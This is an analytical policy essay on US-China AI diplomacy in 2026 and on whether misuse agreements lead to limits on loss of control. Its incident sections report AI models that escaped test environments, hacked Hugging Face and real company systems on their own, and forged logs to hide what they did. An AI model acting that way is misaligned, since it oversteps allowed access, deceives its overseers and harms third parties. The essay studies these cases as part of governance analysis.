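# Do AI misuse agreements lead to limits on loss of control, or replace them?

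## What misuse agreements and loss-of-control limits ask of governments

A *misuse agreement* is an agreement between states to stop non-state actors from using artificial intelligence (AI) to cause serious harm. Non-state actors are people or groups, such as terrorists and criminals, that do not act for a government. A *loss-of-control limit* is a rule that restricts how states and their companies develop or use advanced AI, to prevent *loss of control*, in which AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them in ways those people cannot correct or stop.

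Governments find misuse agreements easier to discuss than limits on loss of control. In May 2026, the United States and China were preparing a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful AI models, David Lawder reported for Reuters. Some people who work on AI policy expect such agreements to make it easier to agree on limits to AI development itself, while others fear that governments will sign them and stop there.

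Kyle Chan describes what a misuse agreement might contain in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese members of a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The American and Chinese governments would agree on common safety guidelines for the models that their companies release, including blocks on answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The guidelines have to be common because an attacker blocked by American models could otherwise use a Chinese one. The governments would also share information about people who had tried to use models for such purposes, and open an emergency line so that if a group attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other, officials could establish the facts before anyone retaliated.

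Loss-of-control limits apply to developers. Most of the proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would regulate a model according to the amount of computation used to train it. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can detect and count the chips that supply it. The proposed thresholds differ by a factor of ten thousand, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold might have to pass outside audits, hand the work to an international laboratory or, in some proposals, stop.

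The simplest version is a *compute cap*, an upper limit on the computation that anyone may use to train one model. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models would keep improving even under a low cap, because data and algorithms would keep getting better. Other drafts also prohibit some research, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of the most capable systems.

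### The incidents of July 2026

If a terrorist group asks a model for help making a biological weapon, the harmful aim is human and the model is a tool. Governments can respond by having the AI company block the answer and report the user, and having laboratory suppliers refuse orders for materials. The incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 involved no person with a harmful aim.

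On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts an online library of AI technology, while OpenAI was evaluating them (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). The models had broken out of an internal testing environment, and Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, wrote that they decided on the attack autonomously. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) reported that two models took part, one of them unreleased, and that they wanted information that would help them do well on a test.

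Nine days later Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to an unintended internet connection in an outside evaluator's test environment. Only one of the three Claude models was an internal research model, as Tolomia (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Claude AI models breached three real companies during cybersecurity tests*, although press accounts often refer to "internal models".

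These incidents were much smaller than the scenarios that worry researchers, and they don't meet the full definition of loss of control because people regained control of the models. Still, Helen Toner, who directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes her in urging both governments to discuss loss of control.

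Anthropic blamed both its own operational security and two faults in the models. The models may have interpreted signs of a real internet connection in a way that let them keep treating the environment as a simulation, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better test environments address the security problem. The faults in the models are more troubling, because a more capable system with the same faults could do more damage before anyone intervened.

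A misuse agreement on Chan's pattern would have done little about any of this. Agreed safeguards for publicly released models would not have applied, because Anthropic had deliberately run the models without their cyber safeguards so that evaluators could measure their capabilities. Rules on refusing customers or reporting suspects would not have helped either, because the case involved no customer or suspect. The rules that matter in such a case cover how the developer isolates its tests, how it trains, and when it has to stop. Of Chan's proposals, only the emergency line fits both misuse and loss of control, because a country that suffers an intrusion needs to find out quickly who or what is behind it.

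The boundary is not always this clear. Michael O'Hanlon, also writing in the Brookings essays, cites AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's worry that a superintelligent AI could manipulate a person into creating and releasing a lethal virus. The attack would look like bioterrorism, and controls on laboratory supplies might stop it. But the aim would have come from the AI system, which would still be running after the person was arrested.

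### Why misuse agreements cost governments less

Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings essays, gives the plainest explanation of why misuse agreements ask less of governments than loss-of-control limits do. Zheng argues that cooperation against non-state actors has an advantage over military or economic talks because it depends less on mutual restraint than on a shared interest in denying dangerous capabilities to third parties. The objective is "not to constrain each other's AI development" but to keep outsiders, who take no part in the talks, away from the most destabilising capabilities and the inputs that make them possible.

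Governments are also more likely to comply with misuse agreements than with loss-of-control limits. A government that neglected its side of a misuse agreement would usually leave its own hospitals and power grids open to the same attackers, so it has a reason to comply even when nobody checks.

Under a loss-of-control limit, the signatory itself gives up part of the economic gain it expects from more powerful AI. It also accepts an outside constraint on a technology about which its own views may change within months, and Finke treats such changes as a threat to any agreement of this kind. The leading country risks its lead as well. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Lawder reported that on the day of the May announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called keeping the lead "of utmost importance".

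Another problem is cheating. *AI Dialogue with China*, an R Street Institute paper that advises Washington to talk but sign nothing, argues that a limit gives an edge to any party that breaks it while others comply. It adds that outsiders cannot tell a compliant research programme from one in breach. Bessent reasoned similarly in September, saying the United States could not pause because China would not.

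Zheng's contrast holds best for misuse agreements that require little of governments, and an agreement requires little as long as it leaves out the models that misusers would find most convenient. Chinese companies release most of their models as *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's knowledge. A terrorist can strip the safeguards from such a model, so an agreement that took misuse seriously would eventually have to deal with open releases. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, warn that Beijing would see pressure over open releases as a backdoor way of restraining its competitiveness. Qi Haotian, another of the Chinese essayists, wants safeguards to target defined high-risk uses and to avoid broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities.

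The burden of a loss-of-control limit can change too, because it depends on what a government believes. The reply to Bessent, given in the subtitle of *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026), is that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A government that agreed would see a limit as protection. The Center for American Progress makes a narrower appeal to self-interest, suggesting that China's Communist Party should fear a rogue American model as a threat to its own rule. As a precedent, Finke observes that states accepted international nuclear inspections, an intrusion with no earlier parallel, because they strongly believed in the danger of nuclear war. Few governments have shown a comparable belief in the danger of loss of control.

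### The stepping-stone view and the substitute view

On the *stepping-stone view*, misuse agreements make later loss-of-control limits more likely. The reasoning runs as follows.

1. Two rival governments sign a narrow agreement about a danger that both fear from outsiders.
2. To carry it out, their officials and technical experts meet regularly, name contact points, and compare methods of testing models.
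3. Each side learns whether the other keeps its word, and both end up with offices, procedures and working relationships that they did not have before.
4. A loss-of-control limit is now easier to negotiate and to check, and governments that would have refused it at the outset accept it.

Chinese and American writers on the bilateral talks agree on the early steps. In the Brookings essays, Qi argues for "incremental and modular" cooperation, because limited projects let each side build confidence and test assumptions with little political exposure. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University, thinks misuse by non-state actors offers the clearest early opening. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao treats malfunctions of advanced systems as a separate area for joint work and suggests that emergency contact points could grow into more formal crisis mechanisms.

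Fewer of them commit to the last step. MacCarthy and Schonander allow that red lines and restrictions on releasing models might enter the talks after gradual confidence-building, but say the goal should not be arms control or even shared norms. The Center for American Progress does commit to it. It wants the two governments to begin with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat" that they can later widen, and it sees the American interest in keeping models from non-state actors as a possible indirect way into the larger subject.

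On the *substitute view*, the same agreement takes the place of loss-of-control limits and makes them less likely.

1. The two governments sign the narrow agreement.
2. Signing uses up *diplomatic capital*, meaning the leaders' attention, negotiators' time, concessions and domestic support that a government can spend on agreements.
3. Each government now has the protection it wanted most. It has less reason to make concessions on the harder question, and its rival can no longer hold back cooperation on misuse in exchange for them.
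4. Leaders announce that they have dealt with the catastrophic risks of AI, and the public and the press turn to other things.
5. Frontier development, the building of the most capable models, goes on without a limit that governments under more pressure would have accepted.

No full published statement of this view about AI agreements appears to exist, but parts of it turn up in arguments about other subjects. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) worried that laws meant to keep humanity alive would be "ground down into ineffective compromises" by ordinary political bargaining. This is close to the substitute view but not the same, because it concerns the dilution of strong legislation. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* described the change as reflecting a "potentially dangerous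 narrowing of focus" from general harms to hostile actors.

There is at least one example of the fourth step. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), cites the protocol against terrorists and rogue actors as evidence that the great powers are converging on AI's most catastrophic risks. A reader could easily take those risks to include loss of control.

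MIRI has the strongest reasons to think that misuse agreements replace limits on loss of control, but it does not hold that view consistently. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also by MIRI researchers, favours early agreements on shared interests such as nonproliferation, provided that they keep later monitoring agreements possible. An appendix to MIRI's draft treaty recommends hotlines with China and joint standards on weapons-related risks as groundwork that governments could start on now. These recommendations are for steps that keep the strong measure possible, whereas MIRI's objection in 2024 was to compromises that replace it. It is difficult to tell in advance which of these a given agreement will do.

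### The counterfactual question

On the stepping-stone view, governments are more likely to adopt a loss-of-control limit if they first sign a misuse agreement, whereas the substitute view is that signing makes this less likely. The disagreement is about a counterfactual, since governments will either sign first or not, and we can observe only what follows from the choice they make. The mechanisms behind both views can also operate at once, in which case the question is which has the larger effect.

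The order of events is therefore weak evidence on its own. If a limit follows a misuse agreement, something else, such as another incident like those of July, may have led governments to both. If no limit follows, governments might not have agreed to one anyway. That second possibility deserves weight. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), presenting MIRI's draft treaty at a conference, wrote that the political will for it does not yet exist. If *p₀* is close to zero, there is almost no prospect of a limit for a misuse agreement to displace, and the substitute view can hardly be right about the near future.

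Other signs point to a higher *p₀*. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 asking Washington to back international efforts to pace automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, according to the Center for American Progress. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the talks with China to produce constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities, though MacCarthy and Schonander criticise him for aiming too high.

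The answer also depends on what would happen without a misuse agreement. An agreement probably helps if the alternative is no talks at all, since it at least brings the relevant officials together, but it may not if the alternative is talks that begin with loss of control. Such talks are conceivable, since the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* comes from a group that travelled to China with loss of control as its shared focus. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two views comes from comparing the same agreement with different alternatives.

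Even a small difference between *p₁* and *p₀* could matter a lot. *The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45 percent in roughly today's conditions and about 7 percent under a strong, enforced international agreement with a slowdown. Greenblatt has since revised the estimate, and such numbers are guesses. On the original figures, a misuse agreement that raised or lowered the chance of the strong agreement by five percentage points would change the risk of takeover by almost two percentage points.

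## What the United States and China agreed about AI in 2026

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up an *incident channel*, a direct line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Neither government had agreed to slow or limit AI development, and neither appears to have published the text of the protocol on non-state actors, the misuse agreement that Bessent announced in May.

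### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in San Francisco the previous November. *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang, 2024) described an "in-depth, professional and constructive exchange of views". Each government published its own account, but they issued no joint statement and began no joint project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Almost a year later, Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) rated the outcomes as modest, and MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting stalled.

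In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter AI Safety in China (2026) credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. If that is right, a meeting that seemed to achieve very little led within six months to a limit on how the two states use AI. This is fair but weak evidence for the stepping-stone view. Neither government was likely to want a machine deciding on nuclear war, so they gave up little by making the promise. The agreement also led no further at the time, since officials did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

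### The protocol announced in May

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 14 May Bessent told the American business channel CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are gonna start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Awesome Capital's blog post *Bessent* (2026) has the fullest version of his remarks.

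According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, officials' immediate fear was that criminals or terrorists would disrupt financial markets with Mythos, an Anthropic model that had exposed major security flaws in software. Bessent's department was already working with the eleven largest American banks to repair such flaws, which may be part of why a treasury secretary led talks on AI.

Bessent said that Beijing was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, and he doubted that the same discussions would happen if China were leading. He said the US government would start from "US best practices, US values" and then "roll those out to the world".

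The two governments almost certainly did not sign the protocol in Beijing, although some news aggregators have reported that they did. Bessent and Reuters both used the future tense when describing it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists results ranging from Boeing aircraft to poultry imports, but nothing on AI. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments on this issue", as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent ranked the "AI protocols" among the three most important achievements of the visit, but according to AI Safety in China, he was describing future talks.

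### The agenda and China's conditions

By July the two governments were planning a first round of talks for September, before Xi's visit to Washington, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In late August Bessent previewed the American agenda at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina. The agenda reportedly included guardrails to stop non-state actors from obtaining powerful models, the aim he had given in May.

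At about the same time, the state broadcaster China Central Television published a post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions for the talks. The first, in a translation quoted by the Center for American Progress, was that the two sides distinguish "what constitutes a genuine security threat and what is merely technological competition". China regards American controls on chip exports as an attempt to hold back its development, so it had an interest in stopping Washington from presenting competitive measures as safety measures.

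The second condition was that Washington show, before proposing any rules, that they would be "equally effective against its own companies". The broadcaster singled out Anthropic and asked whether Washington should first investigate its own companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict the release of models.

The Center for American Progress argues that Washington had already met most of the second condition. Over the summer the US government had used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable models off the market for weeks, and it had persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. It had also exempted Chinese open-weight models from its framework for testing new systems. The Center quotes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of the most dangerous AI capabilities. The proposal went further towards shared limits than anything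 Bessent had publicly proposed, although nobody had said which capabilities it would cover.

Xi had also called on governments to "ensure that AI is always under human control" in a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China sponsors. Most coverage of that speech dealt with his other main point, the openness of AI models.

*US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, a 5 September Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post, gave more details of the American agenda. One source said that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information. OpenAI and outside researchers had recently disclosed that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models took part in the Hugging Face attack and forged logs to hide what they had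 done, so an "AI-directed" attack could now be one with no criminal behind it.

The same source said that the American side wanted to bring up *distillation*, the training of one company's model on the outputs of another's. White House officials had accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model in this way. Washington therefore planned to raise a commercial grievance and a shared danger in the same talks, which China's first condition was meant to prevent. Plans were still unsettled, and a White House official denied that any AI meeting was scheduled for the middle of the month.

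On 8 September Bessent ruled out a pause in AI development: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress points out that this argument depends on a prediction about China. A Chinese offer to slow down would remove Bessent's stated objection, though he might then raise another. There is no sign that either government asked the other whether it would slow down.

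### The alert proposal and the September texts

The talks opened in Manhattan on 20 September and covered trade as well as AI. Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent proposed a system in which each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent told reporters that the two leading AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency", and he described the proposed system as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty.

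Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips or the equipment for making them. Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than anything else, but with them excluded, China had little prospect of winning a concession on chips in return for one on AI safety. The Chinese response was polite and vague. Li called the talks "not bad", and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges". Neither Li nor the official Chinese summary took up the American proposal.

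Xi met Trump at the White House on 24 September and said that the two countries could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By the end of the visit the presidents had accepted the alert proposal, but they did not issue a joint text. The White House published the US version, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September Washington time. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese version, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day, and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the same wording on AI.

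| | The White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

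The American name is misleading. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human, and a dialogue on that subject would have to deal with loss of control. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) explains that Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text does not use it.

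The two governments' only commitments on AI were to exchange views and set up a line of communication. The AI item is seventh of eight in the Chinese list. The Associated Press reported no major breakthroughs from the visit (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, ABC News, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

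The AI passages in the two texts do not mention non-state actors. Four months after Bessent announced a protocol on misuse, the governments had instead agreed on a channel for AI incidents of any kind. These could include a terrorist group's attack using AI or an attack that no person intended, like the one on Hugging Face.

### New York and Shenzhen, November

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York at the gala of the nonprofit National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarises the prepared text, which the Treasury released. He expected the two governments "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that he also expected them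 to discuss "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". He added that the need to engage in "new areas of risk management" would grow as AI advanced.

Testing before release went beyond the May protocol. The protocol was about who gets hold of a finished model, while the tests examine what a developer has built. But exchanging best practices only means that the governments tell each other how they test. Neither would have to test anything or hold back a model that did badly.

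It is also unclear whether China had agreed to discuss testing. In the Xinhua article *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, Shi and Liu (2026) reported Bessent's remarks about shared risks and misunderstandings but left out the part about testing. In their account, the two countries were "currently establishing" the dialogue, although the White House had described it as established in September.

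Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had nonetheless reached an agreement on military AI. Reuters reported his words in a story published as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the agreement in several ways in one interview:

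- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes".
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version covers every military decision that involves AI, down to a single drone choosing a target. The other two cover only major actions, and the last could allow a commander to approve an operation and leave AI systems to conduct it. None specifies how much a human must know or decide in order to be "involved".

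Even on the narrowest reading, the agreement goes beyond the one in Lima, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. It comes closer to a loss-of-control limit than anything else the two governments discussed in 2026, because it would restrict what they do with their own AI systems. But it would not affect how companies train or release models, so it would have made no difference to the incidents of July. The evidence for the agreement is thin, since Reuters reported it on Bessent's word alone.

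### What changed between May and November

In May Bessent spoke only of keeping models away from non-state actors. By November American officials were also describing alerts about serious incidents, tests before release and human control over military action. Most of these additions appear in American accounts. The texts China published in September mention only risks, benefits and incidents, although Xi raised human control more than once in his speeches.

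Each government's aims have changed much less. The United States wants to keep its lead, to stop attackers from using the most capable models, and to hear quickly about serious incidents in China. It opposes broad regulation, and at the G20 meetings in North Carolina it urged other members to take a hands-off approach. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories' technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

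China wants Washington to separate security from competition, apply any rules to American companies as well, and ease chip controls. Its officials talk about development and safety together, and Guo's statement in May put promoting AI before improving its governance. Xi's calls for human control suggest that Beijing would discuss loss of control, and the proposal for joint testing suggests that it might consider shared rules, but neither is an offer to slow down.

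Neither the published texts nor Bessent's account of Shenzhen includes a commitment to slow or limit AI development. In November, the United States moved to limit China's AI development without limiting its own. Two days before the APEC summit opened, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

The talks began with misuse by terrorists and criminals and widened within six months to incidents, testing and the military. That fits the stepping-stone view, but the governments had not concluded a misuse agreement when the talks widened, so an agreement cannot have caused the change. At most, the order of events shows what can happen once two rivals start talking about misuse. Before the talks widened, the July incidents also gave both governments a reason to discuss systems that act without instructions,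 though they might have done so anyway. In September the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", added to the pressure, and the heads of several AI companies then called for stricter regulation.

### What the governments have not published

The incident channel is the year's most concrete result, but the public knows little about how it will work. In September, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither government had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that the threshold was still unknown, as were the staff who would run the channel and the steps either side should take after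 an alert.

For loss of control, the most important detail is how serious an incident must be before a government reports it. Bessent said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. If "serious" means that an attack has damaged the other country, governments will mainly use the channel to explain harm that has already happened. A lower threshold could cover a model that escapes from a test environment and is caught before it does any harm. Reporting such a case would give the other government some evidence of how well a developer controls its systems. But governments would be much more reluctant to report it, because it would expose a weakness in one of their leading companies.

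The two militaries have promised to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", in the words of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Neither government has explained how this would fit with the AI channel. For instance, it is not clear which channel officials would use if an AI system broke into a military network.

It is unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for it. IANS took the "next exchange" to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent had said this meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count it as the session. There appears to be no public account of a separate meeting of experts, and Reuters did not mention one in its report on the summit.

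Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Reuters lists tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce as the issues left for that meeting, and does not list AI.

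## How bodies set up against misuse could take on loss of control

Political scientists use the term *functional spillover* for the way cooperation on a narrow task can lead governments to cooperate on related ones. With AI, this might start with an office that the United States and China set up to deal with terrorists and criminals. The office hires people who understand the models, writes procedures for handling alerts, and agrees on working definitions of terms such as "serious incident". Then an alert arrives about an intrusion that nobody ordered, like the one at Hugging Face in July. The staff already have the contacts and technical knowledge to deal with it, so the two governments widen the office's mandate, which is easier than negotiating a second body.

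### Functional spillover

The idea goes back to David Mitrany, a political theorist who argued in the 1940s that states should build international agencies around particular shared tasks, with each task determining its agency's form and scope. According to *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), people working on the United Nations Charter considered this approach, especially in creating the UN's specialised agencies.

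In 1958, the American political scientist Ernst Haas used the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries had founded earlier that decade, to explain why cooperation might grow beyond its first task. Niemann and Schmitter (2009), in *Neofunctionalism*, distinguish several pressures in his account. One is technical. A common market in coal and steel works badly if each country keeps its own transport policy, so integrating one sector creates a reason to integrate the next. Another comes from companies, unions and officials, who learn that joint solutions work and start to ask for more. A third comes from the staff of the common institutions, who want larger powers and help governments trade concessions.

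In 1957 the six countries founded a general economic community and an atomic energy community, which seemed to confirm the theory. But both were new organisations, separate from the first, so the savings from widening an existing mandate cannot have been the main reason for founding them. Haas also expected a European political community to emerge within about twelve years. It did not, and in the mid-1970s he declared the theory obsolete. Interest in it revived when European integration sped up again in the 1980s.

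Later versions of the theory hold that spillover happens only under certain conditions. Leon Lindberg, an early colleague of Haas, held that the original task must depend on other areas of policy and that governments must want to continue. Niemann and Schmitter add that officials must find the connection compelling, which is most likely when the original goal is very important and they cannot reach it otherwise. Their example is free movement within the European Union, where governments were unwilling to stop checking people at internal borders without common rules on external borders, visas and asylum.

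A misuse agreement meets this test only in part. The connection is strongest for cyberattacks, because officials who trace an AI-driven intrusion have to consider whether anyone ordered it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because a laboratory supplier can screen its customers equally well whether or not AI companies can control their models. Even for cyberattacks, the pressure is to trace incidents and isolate tests properly, not to cap compute, since a cap would not help anyone respond to an alert.

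The US-China arrangements also lack the kind of staff that Haas's argument relied on. The European institutions had their own employees, whose careers depended on the common project. The incident channel connects two national governments, so any push to widen it would have to come from officials inside each one, who answer to superiors with other priorities.

### Hoffmann's objection

In 1965 President Charles de Gaulle withdrew France's ministers from the European Community's meetings in the "empty chair" crisis. Stanley Hoffmann, in *Obstinate or Obsolete* (1966), took the crisis as a sign that spillover had limits. He argued that governments will accept occasional losses on tariffs or farm prices because they expect to gain overall, but that they don't reason this way about foreign policy and defence, which he called "high politics". There, no gain elsewhere makes up for a loss on a vital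 issue, and governments prefer the risks of relying on themselves to the risks of a process they don't control.

Supporters of integration hoped to remove national sovereignty gradually, like the leaves of an artichoke. Hoffmann replied that an artichoke has a heart, and that governments become more watchful as integration gets closer to it. He also thought spillover depended on ambiguity. Governments join a process with an unclear destination because each hopes to get the outcome it wants, and they stop doing so once they stand to lose more. He expected large powers to be harder to satisfy than small ones, since they have more to lose outside economic policy.

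European history gives Hoffmann considerable support. The six coal and steel countries signed a treaty for a common army in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. Three years later, the same countries agreed on a common market. But borders and asylum are also close to the core of state power, and European governments eventually made common rules on both. Niemann and Schmitter note that later defenders of the theory pointed to the long-run growth in the powers of European institutions after the "empty chair". That growth took decades, and AI is moving faster.

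Washington and Beijing both treat the most capable AI models as a source of national power, so frontier development is among the matters Hoffmann expected states to keep under their own control. But not all work on loss of control is in that category. Governments could let a joint office investigate accidents in which AI systems escaped control and still refuse to discuss how large a model their companies may train. A misuse body could then work on loss of control without ever setting limits to prevent it.

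Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, described several outcomes other than spillover, including "spill-around", in which governments set up a separate specialised body for each new problem and keep control of all of them. The US-China arrangements of 2026, which include an AI incident channel and a separate military memorandum on crisis communication, look more like this than like one growing institution.

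### Proposals to start small and widen

The most detailed proposal of this kind is an appendix to MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI describes the appendix's six stages as "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration that rules out certain uses of AI, including the first use of AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, hospitals and election systems. Their governments start to track AI chips, share information about AI developments and fund research on verification.
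2. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials open secure lines to each other. Each year the governments confidentially disclose the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential systems, the hardware involved and the location of data centres, but not the models themselves. They also give notice before training runs above an agreed size.
3. The two governments lead negotiations on a ban on training above a fixed threshold, on moving chips into monitored facilities, and on restricting some research. They test methods of checking how the chips are used.
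4. The participating governments put the agreement into force.
5. States use the time gained to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, and on economic and political disruption.
6. Once they have solved these problems, they develop superintelligence safely.

The early stages contain little about non-state actors. In the first stage, the two governments restrain their own cyberattacks, which neither promised to do in 2026. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, so Washington and Beijing have already departed from the order. The hardest step is from the second stage to the third, when governments that have mostly talked and disclosed information have to accept limits. MIRI writes that each stage reinforces the next but doesn't explain what would persuade a reluctant government to take this step. Hoffmann would expect the process to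 stop at the second stage.

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is closer to the misuse route. It expects a process of at least one to two years to produce technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight, and narrow confidence-building measures. At a minimum, these measures would cover misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Only "in the most optimistic scenario" would they also cover loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

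The main obstacle in this account is an "expertise-authority gap". In Washington, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the most experience testing advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one, while the security agencies have more authority but know less about the models. In Beijing, the Cyberspace Administration decides which AI services may operate, but much of the relevant expertise is in CnAISDA, a network of research institutes. CnAISDA does no testing of its own, though some of its members do.

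The 2024 Geneva talks between the United States and China show how a lack of permanent expert staff can keep work on misuse from extending to loss of control. Asia Society writes that the channel did not survive the change of American administration, mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran it without technical capacity or authority over the models. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the Americans did send technical experts, but that China sent political and foreign policy officials and the discussion drifted into trade. On either account, the channel never acquired permanent expert staff who could have taken on a new problem.

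Asia Society also warns that a process designed for cyber defence may miss questions of autonomous behaviour and control. The American executive order of June 2026 has this bias because it directs security agencies to test models for cyber capabilities. They test against a classified benchmark, and a secret threshold would be hard to turn into a definition shared with China. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee issued in September 2025, covers both misuse and loss of control and grades the risks. If an office took its definitions from the Chinese document, they would include loss of control from the start.

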